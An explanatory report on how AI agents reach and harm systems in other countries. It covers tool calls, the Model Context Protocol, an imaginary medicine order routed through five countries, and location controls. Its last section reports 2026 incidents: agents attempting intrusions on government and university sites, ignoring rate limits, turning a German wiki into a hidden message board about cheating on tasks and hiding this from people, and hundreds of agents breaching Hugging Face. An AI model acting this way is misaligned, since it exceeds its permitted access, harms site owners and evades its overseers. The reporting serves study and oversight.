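# Why AI agents can cause harm across borders

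## AI agents, tool calls and the meaning of cross-border harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions with little human direction. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it search the web, send messages, make payments or run programs. In 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, described agents that work on their own for hours, write and debug code, manage email and calendars, and shop. Agents do much of this work over the internet, so an agent that someone starts in one country can read, change or damage something in another.

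An agent usually involves two parties. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work. They may be in different countries, and the people the agent affects may be in a third.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot produces an answer and leaves the rest to its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that an agent interacts directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking website, and that it can adapt to incomplete instructions in a way traditional software cannot. This adaptability is probably the more important difference for harm abroad. A programmer who writes a conventional script specifies which servers it will contact, but a manager who asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier of a machine part specifies none, and may never learn which ones the agent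 contacted or where they were.

An agent works in a loop. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, the agent perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the consequences, repeating these steps until it reaches its goal or exhausts its budget.

The acting happens through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request by which an agent makes other software do something, such as search, pay, send or run code. The language model itself only generates text, so the mechanism needs a second program, the runtime, to carry the request out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) sets out the sequence:

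1. The model receives a list of the available tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it requires.
2. If the task needs a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The runtime executes any valid request.
4. The result goes back to the model together with the original task, and the model either answers or writes another request.

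Many tools pass the request on to an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Weather services, banks and booking sites have APIs.

Suppose a woman in Toronto asks an agent for a hotel room in Lisbon on a certain night for under 150 euros. A chatbot would suggest hotels, but the agent plans a search and then a booking. Its first tool call sends the city, date and price limit to a travel company's API, which returns three rooms. The model compares them, picks the one with free cancellation and makes a second call with the guest's name and card details. If the hotel's system returns an error, the agent tries the next room. Once the booking succeeds, a hotel in Portugal has one fewer room to sell, and the woman in Toronto may not have approved any of the steps.

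The deployer's setup determines how many steps an agent takes before a human checks it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of deployers in which 68% restricted their agents, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened. Other products let users turn such checks off.

### Reading, changing and running code

An agent's tools determine what it can do to a distant computer. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published by the US government agency NIST in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, separates perception tools, which take in information, from reasoning tools, such as calculators and memory, and action tools, which directly affect the environment. It also sorts tools by permission, from read-only access to full write access. For studying harm abroad, it is useful to combine the two schemes and distinguish the powers to read data, change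 data and run code.

Reading covers searches, database queries and downloads. It changes little on the remote system, but it still carries risks. An agent can read private information, and it can also take in hostile instructions. In a technique called prompt injection, an attacker plants commands on a web page in the hope that an agent will follow them. According to Stein's analysis, an agent with access to the open web is more likely to encounter such commands, but it can carry them out only if it also has tools to act.

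Tools for changing things let an AI agent book, pay, post, edit or delete. The designer of such a tool usually fixes in advance what it can change, so a calendar tool can edit only calendars.

Running code removes most of that limit. A program that the agent has just written can make any request that the machine's network connection and passwords permit, including requests that no tool designer thought of. NIST classes code execution as an action tool, but also describes it as "plausibly unlimited" unless someone constrains it. An agent that controls a web browser or a whole desktop has an almost equally wide range of actions. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, the field has moved from fixed function calls towards running code and navigating ordinary user interfaces.

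Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the leading open standard for connecting agents to tools. Over those 16 months, action tools, a category that includes running code, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a computer, accounted for most of the increase.

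However, these figures count installations, and an installed tool may never run. Stein could match only about a fifth of the tool packages to download figures, and he cautions that the data may mostly reflect what software developers are trying out. The location data are even less useful here. About half of the downloads he could locate came from the United States, but an internet address shows where somebody installed a tool, and the tool's actions may take effect elsewhere. The figures are good evidence that agents are gaining the power to change things, but they are almost no help in estimating how many of those changes happen abroad.

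### Effect and harm

A cross-border effect is any change or access in one country that results from an agent that is run or directed from another. A cross-border harm is a cross-border effect that damages people, property, services, rights or public functions. The Lisbon booking is a cross-border effect but not a harm. Most of what agents do abroad is presumably harmless too.

Three cases show what counts as cross-border harm. Suppose a company in Canada sends an agent to a Norwegian health agency's website.

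In the first case, the agent downloads a public table of hospital waiting times. The agent is run in Canada and the access happens in Norway, so this is a cross-border effect, but it harms nobody. If thousands of agents requested the table at once and the site went down for patients, the same download would contribute to damage to a service.

In the second case, the agent copies a file that the agency never meant to publish. Whether this causes harm depends on what the file contains. If it holds patients' names and diagnoses, the copying immediately damages their right to privacy, even though every record stays intact. If it holds a list of internal file names, no patient is worse off, but the agency still has to spend staff time and money finding out what happened, and the list might help a later attacker. Whether to call that a harm is a matter of judgement, and it seems fair to call it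 a small one.

In the third case, the agent alters a record, for example by deleting an allergy from a patient's file. The damage may come weeks later, when a doctor prescribes the wrong drug. Alterations are generally the most dangerous of the three because other people and programs keep relying on the altered record. But the hotel booking shows that alteration alone is not the test.

Whether an agent had permission to access a system can affect who is liable, but it does not determine how much harm the agent caused. An agent with a valid trading account can lose a great deal of other people's money, while one that enters a system unlawfully may damage nothing. Real incidents can fall between these cases. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the Australian government's disclosure that an agent had reached public and non-public files on a health statistics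 site. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the prime minister's further allegation that the agent had written files there was still under investigation on 24 September 2026.

International lawyers already have a definition of cross-border harm, but it is narrower than the one used here. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted articles on dangerous activities such as those that pollute a neighbour's air or water. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), in the Centre for International Law's text, defines "harm" as harm to persons, property or the environment, and "transboundary harm" as such harm in a place under the jurisdiction or control of a state other than the state of origin. The two states need not share a border,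 so this part of the definition suits the internet well. But the articles apply only to a risk of significant harm through an activity's "physical consequences". A blackout caused by an agent might qualify, but a copied medical file or a manipulated election would be hard to fit in. The definition used here also covers harm to rights, services and public functions, because many of the feared effects of agents are of these kinds. The 2001 articles may therefore offer no rule for some of the harms it includes.

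The articles also define the state of origin as the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the activity is planned or carried out. A chemical plant usually has one state of origin, but an AI agent may have a developer in one country, a deployer in a second and rented computers in a third.

### Where the harm comes from

The first source is the agent itself, through error or uninstructed conduct. An error is a failure at the task, such as paying the wrong account. Stein cites errors by agents in use that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Uninstructed conduct is something the agent does that nobody asked for, perhaps because it helps with the task. The gravest form in this field is uninstructed intrusion, in which an agent breaks into a computer system without authorisation or instruction.

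Misuse is harm that a person, not necessarily the deployer, deliberately causes through an agent. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make someone else's agent transfer money, this is still misuse because the attacker intended the result, even though the deployer is a victim. Stein cites cryptocurrency thefts carried out this way worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Interaction failure is harm that arises from how several agents respond to one another, even though each may work as designed. For example, two pricing agents might push each other's prices up even if neither is faulty. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns of a more dangerous spiral in which two sides trade escalating cyberattacks, and notes that agents interacting at scale could develop properties that none of them has alone. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which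 the Australian government commissioned, covers agents that interact across organisations. There is much less evidence of actual damage here. Stein wrote in March 2026 that structural risks, which include interaction failure, were "mostly theoretical" and had not yet materialised.

Any of these can start a cascade, in which a failure in one part of a connected system sets off failures in others. The term refers to how the damage spreads, whatever started it.

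The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond closely to misuse and to the agent's own conduct. The third is mainly about labour markets and human autonomy, so interaction failure needs its own heading.

### The claim, and what would support it

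On 16 September 2025 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, published *AI Agents and Global Governance*, a policy brief by the legal scholar Talita Dias. The brief argued that agents able to act on outside systems could amplify known risks and create new ones, and that in a closely connected world many of these "could cross national borders". Its companion essay in Just Security, *Governing AI Agents Globally*, argued that agents' actions and harms "can easily cross borders" because many agents operate online.

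The argument that AI agents can cause harm across borders has two steps. The first, that an online action can reach another country, is nearly self-evident and equally true of an email. The second, that harm crosses borders as easily as the action does, needs evidence about particular systems, because a foreign computer may reject the request or grant only read access, or a clerk may catch the mistake before anyone suffers from it. Viruses and fraudsters also crossed borders long before agents did, so the argument needs to explain what agents add. Chan and colleagues' second contrast implies the best answer, which is that an agent fills in the gaps in its instructions and so can affect a foreign system that neither its developer nor its deployer had in mind.

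The brief's executive summary names two cross-border harms, electoral interference and the disruption of critical infrastructure. The essay adds two examples of how agents could cause harm. An agent that posts on social media may spread falsehoods, either through its own errors or because someone exploits it, and an agent that writes code may introduce a security hole or help build malicious software. The essay also lists energy, finance, education, health care, transport and telecommunications as sectors in which agents "may eventually be deployed".

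The wording matters because nearly all of this was a forecast. By September 2025 people were already using agents to write code, make purchases and book appointments, but the essay presents their use in those critical sectors as a prospect. Partnership on AI's *Shaping Global AI Governance at the 80th UNGA* likewise presented the brief as "anticipatory guidance" on potential harms. Dias also described agents that act on outside systems as "not yet widespread", which soon became outdated. Six months later Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, wrote that agents "have entered the mainstream", and in August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) described mounting incidents. Wider use makes the forecasts easier to check but does not confirm them, since an incident may begin and end in one country.

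Governments have to decide before the checking is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

There are several kinds of evidence, and each can establish something different. Technical analysis of networks, tools and permissions shows that a harm is possible, but not that it has happened or is likely. Server records and incident reports show that something did happen, but the company or government that holds the records often decides what to publish, and unnoticed cases are not counted. Experiments can show causes, because the researcher changes one condition and holds the others constant, but a simulated market or a test network may lack the safeguards, or the confusion, of a real one. Past failures of connected systems, such as blackouts and market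 crashes, show how damage spreads between parts of a system and sometimes between countries. Most of them involved no AI agent, so they are useful for predicting what would follow a failure, but hardly useful for predicting how often agents will cause one.

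## How one task reaches computers in several countries

Suppose a medicine wholesaler in Canada is running short of the antibiotic amoxicillin. A buyer there asks an agent to find 5,000 packs of capsules for delivery within three weeks, and to order them if the total is under $40,000. The companies are imaginary, but the technology is in ordinary use.

### The path of the order

The buyer's browser sends the instruction to the agent. A US developer runs the agent on computers it rents in a data centre in Ireland. The developer knows the location because it chose the data centre. The wholesaler may know it from the contract, but nothing on the buyer's screen mentions Ireland.

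The model, running in Ireland, writes a tool call containing the medicine, the strength, the quantity and the delivery date. The runtime sends it to a tool server, a computer that offers tools to agents over the internet. A sourcing company operates this one, a rented machine in Singapore. The developer's logs record the server's name and network address, but not necessarily its country. The buyer sees at most a line such as "searching suppliers".

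The sourcing company keeps no stock data of its own, so its software sends the product's name and strength to a database of medicine makers, which an Australian firm runs in Sydney. That firm's logs record a request from Singapore under the sourcing company's account, but nothing about Canada, Ireland or the agent. The list of makers goes back to Singapore and then to Ireland, where the model picks a maker in India.

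The agent places the order through a second tool call, which includes the product, quantity, price, delivery address and a reference to a stored payment method. The call goes to the server in Singapore, which forwards the order to the Indian maker's ordering system in Mumbai. The maker can see the Canadian address but has no reason to suspect that software in Ireland chose the product. A confirmation returns by the same route, and the buyer reads that the order is complete.

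Machines in five countries have now handled the task. The companies controlling them are also based in five countries, with the United States in place of Ireland. The developer can work out the link to India because the maker's name was in the search results, but it has no such clue to the one to Australia. Only the sourcing company's records show the task's full onward route, and the wholesaler has no contract with that company. Which of these countries could act if the order went wrong is a separate, legal question.

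### The Model Context Protocol

The connection between Ireland and Singapore would probably use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard whose tools Stein catalogued. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

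The Agentic AI Foundation describes three participants in MCP: the host is the application the user deals with, the client is a connector inside it, and the server offers the tools. In the example, the host and client run in Ireland. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's own machine and which remote networks cannot reach, from remote servers, which developers put on cloud platforms. A local server may still contact a foreign API, so data can leave the country even when the server runs on the user's machine.

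The client first requests a list of the server's tools. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, each entry in the list has a name and a description of the inputs, and may also include an icon or hints about the tool's behaviour. No standard field gives the country where the tool runs. The call to the tool does not give the country either. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes for the version of 28 July show an example call in which the client sends the tool's name, the search term, the protocol version and its own name and version.

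That July version also removed sessions, so any request can go to any copy of a server. This helps companies handle heavy traffic. It also means that if the sourcing company runs one copy in Singapore and another in Frankfurt, the search and the order may go to different continents a few seconds apart, and the switch won't be visible to the model or the buyer.

### What hides a machine's location, or changes it

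A tool server's location may be hard to find. The agent reaches the server by a domain name, the readable form of an internet address, and a name ending in .sg, for Singapore, can lead to a machine anywhere. Many tool servers' names don't have a country ending at all. Padilla notes that developers often use hosting platforms that issue names on a shared domain, such as vercel.app or hf.space, which identify the platform but not the country.

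Cloud companies divide their data centres into regions, and the customer usually picks one. A Model Context Protocol proposal on routing gives the example of a database tool that takes the region as an input. A single global entry point receives the call and forwards it to Oregon or Belgium, depending on the region given. If the AI model fills in that input, it chooses whether the call goes to North America or Europe.

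A server's cloud region also doesn't show who controls it. The House of Lords Library reports that three US firms held almost two thirds of the global cloud market in 2025, so a server in Singapore or Ireland often belongs to an American company.

A content delivery network makes it even harder to tell where a task runs. It is a set of machines in many countries that answer requests for other companies' sites, typically from the machine closest to the caller. If the sourcing company uses one, the developer's logs may show a connection to Dublin while the program that does the work runs in Singapore.

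A task can also reach more computers through stored credentials. The sourcing company has its own logins for the Australian database and the Indian ordering system, and it uses them on behalf of whoever calls its tools. Such arrangements are common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without the password. Of these, 81 also held permission to act on another service, such as a code-hosting or messaging platform. The 119 were the servers the researchers could test from outside, so the proportion may differ among private corporate servers.

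Finally, the tool may itself be an agent. MCP allows this, and so does Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard designed for the purpose. The Linux Foundation released the first full version of A2A in March 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A2A works between agents on one computer or across the public internet, as *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains. If the sourcing company's agent hires a freight agent, the freight agent chooses its own tools and perhaps the countries they run in.

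The wholesaler's conditions may not reach the next agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that neither protocol passes on the limits a person placed on the use of their data, or the exact authority one agent gave another. A rule such as "keep our customers' names in Canada" holds at the next agent only if somebody builds a separate mechanism to enforce it.

### Where tool servers stand

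The widest measurement of where tool servers are located is *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, a company that scans the public internet. By 28 April 2026, four days after it began looking, Censys had found 12,520 reachable MCP services in 56 countries. Of the 7,697 services that anyone can reach by a numerical address alone, the United States had 3,057 (39.7%), followed by China with 950 and Germany with 720. Singapore had 285 and India 223.

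On these figures, an agent outside the United States that picked a server at random would usually pick a foreign one, though agents do not pick at random. The count covers only servers open to the internet, many of which are probably experiments. It also gives the location of the address that answers, which may only pass requests on to other machines. One address had 177 services behind it, and Censys thinks such addresses relay requests to large pools of machines elsewhere. The dataset was also growing fast, reaching more than 21,000 servers by 6 May.

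A smaller study suggests that outsiders may often see only the content delivery network in front of a server, not the server itself. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 MCP servers from two public directories in June 2025 and reached 76. Of these, 65 (85.5%) were on the network of Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest content delivery networks. That share is likely too high for MCP as a whole, because 56 of the 76 servers came from a single hosting platform. In Censys' much larger count, Amazon had the largest share, with 22.4% of services. Sohail recorded the servers' networks but not their countries.

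None of these studies counts tool calls, so the share that crosses a border remains unknown. Server locations aren't enough to estimate it, because agents might never use a given server in Singapore, while one popular server might receive millions of foreign requests a day. The companies that run the largest agents could presumably estimate the share for the first server each call reaches, using the addresses in their logs.

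### Why long tasks matter

The antibiotic order took two tool calls. An agent that also compared forty makers, checked their licences and booked freight might make a hundred.

Suppose that each call independently has a 2% chance of reaching a country the task has not yet touched. The chance that 100 calls all avoid a new country is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one reaches a new country is about 87%. That chance is about 18% with ten calls and first exceeds 50% with 35.

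The 2% is an illustrative figure, not a measured one, and real calls are not independent. An agent that has found a useful server tends to go back to it. If it used the first server for all 99 later calls, the chance would stay at 2% however long the task ran. Refusals could have the opposite effect if they lead the agent to try one new server after another. The calculation shows only that a small risk per call can become a large one per task, and it measures the agent's reach rather than the harm it might cause.

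### Is this any different from ordinary software?

Ordinary internet software also crosses borders. A news site may load its advertisements from one country and its fonts from another, and a conventional purchasing program could have sent the same order through Singapore to India, so the route alone does not set agents apart. The difference usually cited is that an agent chooses its destinations while running, adapts when a system blocks it, and works in volume.

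An AI agent can choose its tools while it works, and those choices can affect which computers a task reaches. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and use them automatically, and a server may change its list of tools over time. With a conventional script, somebody could find out beforehand where each server was and who ran it. This is harder when the model chooses the tools during the task.

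Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines, also choose their next destination while running, though they mostly just read pages. Many agents have a short, fixed list of tools, so their deployers can know where each request goes first as well as they could with any other program. The argument applies fully only to agents that can browse the web freely, search directories of tools or run their own code.

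Even an agent with fixed tools can send data to places that older software did not. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial system in which an agent replaced a rules engine, a program that applies fixed rules to each case. Customers' data now passed through a searchable document store and the service that ran the model. Both were new points where regulated data could leave the authorised environment, even though the system operated within a single jurisdiction.

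MCP's designers intend agents to adapt. Their documentation advises clients to pass a tool's error messages back to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. Ordinary software also retries, and may switch to a backup server, but only to one that a person has listed. Suppose the Indian maker rejects the order because it exceeds a limit per customer. The agent might cut the quantity, which is harmless. It might split the order in two, which could evade a rule that exists for good reason, or find a maker in Brazil and so bring in a country that nobody had considered. The protocol makes all of these possible, but we can't tell from it how often they happen. Records of what agents have done on foreign systems are much better evidence of that.

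The point about volume is weak at present. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises a report by the security firm Human Security, which analysed more than a quadrillion internet interactions from 2025. Traffic from agents and agent-driven browsers grew enormously that year but remained a tiny percentage of the total, while spam and crawlers reached enormous volumes long ago. The field changes quickly, and volume could come to distinguish agents from this older automation if they keep spreading.

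In a 2025 article on the European Law Blog, L. Jones coined the phrase "agentic tool sovereignty" for the problem of agents that call other companies' tools across jurisdictions on their own initiative. Donnelly writes in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break* that Jones considers the Act's compliance framework "structurally inadequate" for such agents. The model's developer, the agent's builder, the deployer and the tool providers each hold part of the responsibility, and none of them has a complete picture of the agent's decisions and data flows at any given moment.

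The wholesaler's order fits this description, because the US developer does not know about the Australian database and the Australian firm does not know about the agent. A conventional online service also has suppliers that its customers never see, but the company that runs the service normally signs contracts with those suppliers in advance. Donnelly, who writes for a company that sells AI governance software, thinks the Act's definition of an AI system easily covers agents, but largely agrees with Jones about the Act's practical duties. For instance, the Act requires written agreements between certain providers and their suppliers, and a developer cannot have one with the supplier of a tool its agent has just found.

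Jones's argument is strongest for agents that freely choose which companies to deal with. If the US developer had connected its agent only to the sourcing company, the developer could have demanded a list of subcontractors and their countries before the first order.

Warthon (2026), in *AI Agents Across the Atlantic*, a Stanford Law School working paper, reaches a similar view of agents operating between the EU and the United States. Warthon argues that calling tools at run time gives attackers more ways in and makes chains of actions harder to see. Warthon also warns that relying on models, cloud services, APIs and data centres under foreign control leaves one side with less power to hold the other to account. The Canadian wholesaler is in that position even before the agent calls any tool. Warthon's remaining risk, that agents may pursue lawful goals by unlawful or harmful means across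 borders, depends on how agents behave rather than on the layout of a network.

### What location limits, allowlists and approvals can prevent

The wholesaler could insist that the agent run only in Canada. A cloud region setting would keep the developer's own software there, but it has no effect on a tool server that another company operates. A firewall that refuses connections to foreign addresses would block a direct call to Singapore. But if a content delivery network answered the call on the sourcing company's behalf from a machine in Toronto, the firewall would treat the connection as domestic and allow it. No Canadian firewall can stop what the sourcing company then sends to Australia.

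The location of data also does not decide who can demand it. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, a commentary on the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, explains that the proposal would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance, the lowest being infrastructure in the EU. The reasoning is that a provider subject to US law must obey US orders regardless of its contracts.

An allowlist limits an agent to named servers and tools. It is probably the most useful of these controls, because it stops the agent from choosing new destinations. Since July 2026, the outer part of an MCP message has included the tool's name, so a checkpoint on the deployer's network can reject a call without reading its contents.

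But a list of approved tools covers only their names and descriptions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a server can describe one tool and run another. Checking tools in advance is often hard too. Of the 76 servers Sohail reached, 63 required a login before showing their tools. Lists also go out of date. Padilla confirmed 464 live servers in one scan in July 2026, and about three days later 41.6% of them had disappeared. That turnover probably reflects hobby projects more than established suppliers, but a deployer that wants a wide choice of tools will have to keep revising its list. If the agent can run code, the deployer also needs to limit network access.

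An MCP server can attach hints about risk to a tool, for example that it only reads data or that it deals with the outside world. None of the hints gives a country. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog warned in March 2026 that a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. A guarantee that data will not leave should come from network controls or a sandbox, a sealed environment in which the agent runs.

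Approval steps work best on actions that are costly or hard to undo. The July version of MCP lets a server pause during a call and ask the user to confirm. With such a prompt, the buyer could have seen the maker's name, the country and the price before the order went to Mumbai, and refused. However, the server's designer decides what the prompt includes and does not have to mention the country. The protocol's documentation recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call but does not require it. According to the March post, developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead.

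Approval of the order would also have come too late for the search, which had already sent the product details to Singapore and Sydney. That hardly matters for amoxicillin, but if the query had included a patient's name, the same sequence would have disclosed it in two countries before anyone was asked to approve anything. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which are mechanisms for undoing what an agent has done. Rollbacks might cancel an order, but they could not retract information that a company in another country had already read. Chan and colleagues also propose identity binding, which links an agent's actions to a person or company and would at least let the maker in Mumbai find out who is responsible for the order.

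With all of these controls, the agent would run in one region, call one approved sourcing company whose contract names its subcontractors, and wait for a person's approval before buying. The wholesaler could then know most of the countries its orders involve. But the agent could no longer find a supplier that nobody had thought of, which may have been why the wholesaler used it.

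## Agents that entered foreign systems without being told to

In 2026, agents from at least two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, entered outside computer systems without being told to. Far more often, agents only collected public data from other people's websites, though they sometimes persisted to the point of trying to break in.

Most of these agents were probably not working for a customer. Developers train and test a model by giving it many tasks and scoring its answers, and some tasks need the live internet. In those cases the developer is also the deployer, and its agents can reach foreign systems before the model goes on sale.

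Outside researchers reconstructed several of the cases from records on public web services. Others came to light because a company disclosed them.

### What two web services recorded

The website urlquery.net opens web addresses that people or agents submit, normally to check the pages for malicious software, and publishes a report of each visit. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched these reports in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, a study for the nonprofit research lab Transluce. They found about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that potentially came from agents.

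The researchers had to infer which scans came from agents. They looked for patterns, such as a series of requests for the same obscure statistic, and for similarities to agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. They graded the evidence as higher or moderate confidence. The moderate-confidence evidence includes the November 2025 scans for theme-park figures and Thai government data, which may come from different agents. The higher-confidence evidence begins on 6 March 2026 with a search for Thai drug-enforcement statistics, and thousands of similar requests followed from mid-April. The total of 30,000 scans includes both grades, so it is not a count of confirmed agent activity.

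Three of the targets also faced intrusion attempts: the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Each attempt was small, and Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any succeeded. They linked the Australian and Data USA attempts to OpenAI's agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, but could not link the New Mexico attempt to them. In all three cases, the agents seem to have been looking up ordinary facts and to have tried breaking in only after other methods failed.

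*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which the same team published a week later, added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests through the archive to a US Department of Education site, and one series included a crude intrusion attempt that failed. The requests closely match a question in DeepSearchQA, a set of test questions published by Google, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to pupils who reported racial harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used the codes for the year, measure and states in that question. This is unusually good evidence that the agents' task was to answer the question, a task unrelated to hacking.

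The archive also recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, on 28 May and 9 June. The agents were apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen were attacks, which also seem to have failed. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

Across both studies, agents tried to break into five sites, two of them outside the United States. The logs contain no evidence that any attempt succeeded. The second study also found that agents aggressively probed other American government sites, from the White House to state agencies, but it did not find that they accessed any non-public information.

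### The UN trade body and 55 other websites

Agents' heaviest recorded use of an international body's site was at the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), based in Geneva. According to *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents* (Riley, 2026), the engineer Rowan Howard-Jones linked more than 16,000 scans of UNCTAD's statistics site between 13 April and 19 June to these agents. The agents wanted public figures, such as an index of countries' productive capacities. The site limited 82 of the requests, but more kept arriving. Howard-Jones compared this to the conduct of someone who "won't take 'no' for an answer", but did not call it hacking.

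Howard-Jones considers it highly likely that OpenAI ran these agents. Some of the pages they built carried labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1", but anyone could have typed those, and the network addresses are better evidence. Howard-Jones found 54 addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud tied to UNCTAD-related activity on a small public wiki, and 45 of them had also edited a German wiki where OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were active. An Azure address alone would be weak evidence because Azure has many customers, but such a large overlap is hard to explain by chance.

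Howard-Jones started from Transluce's report and relied mainly on scans from the same service. The 16,000 scans therefore probably overlap with Transluce's 30,000, so the two figures should not be added.

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, found that OpenAI agents took data from 55 websites between March and 20 September (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). The sites included the FBI's crime data site, the Mayo Clinic and the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris. Most of the data was public, but the company also reported that agents had created accounts, searched for exposed configuration files and entered staging environments, the test versions of websites that owners don't normally intend for the public. The company could not tell from public records alone whether the agents had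 seen anything sensitive.

The figure of 55 is less well established than Transluce's findings. When Smalley wrote on 1 October, Asymmetric had begun its investigation only days earlier, had explained little about how it reached its conclusions, and had no outside confirmation. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that much of the activity was routine research on publicly available information.

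### The German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, and a moderator noticed the apparent spam and cleaned it up on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. The activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

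The agents had turned the wiki into a message board for one another. *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter, describes messages about cheating on tasks and hiding the behaviour from people. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the pages in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits by agents.

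OpenAI has not publicly explained why its agents did this. The researchers think the agents had to answer difficult research questions and had permission only to read the web, not to post on it.

The damage was slight. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts the wiki, told Satter and Seetharaman in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that its operator spent hours cleaning up. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concluded that nobody had shown measurable harm, though the lost hours are a small harm. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London also considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the site itself a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed.

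Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters reviewed findings from six individuals or groups, and those they spoke to agreed that agents had left messages on more than ten further sites. One investigator counted 18 sites, and one group counted 23. They included a link-shortening service at the University of Toronto and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. Reuters described the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking, but could not check every claim.

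### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was much more serious. OpenAI's agents breached parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure while taking an internal cybersecurity test. Transluce dates the breach to between 9 and 13 July. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

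Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but their assigned task did involve hacking, so the case is weaker evidence than the school-statistics requests of what an agent might do on an ordinary task.

Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI confirmed its own role five days later. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, to investigate. Redwood Research praised the access, which included more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and called the investigation an excellent precedent. But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set the terms. The review covered roughly the week around the breach, gave the researchers only a few days on site and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University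 of Montreal, argued that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access.

Both assessments can be right. The transcripts are far better evidence of what the agents did than any outside log, but one week of transcripts is too little to determine how often agents do such things.

### Cases at Anthropic and Meta

The OpenAI incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents in which a model entered the working systems of a real organisation. The task was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error at a testing partner had left a connection open.

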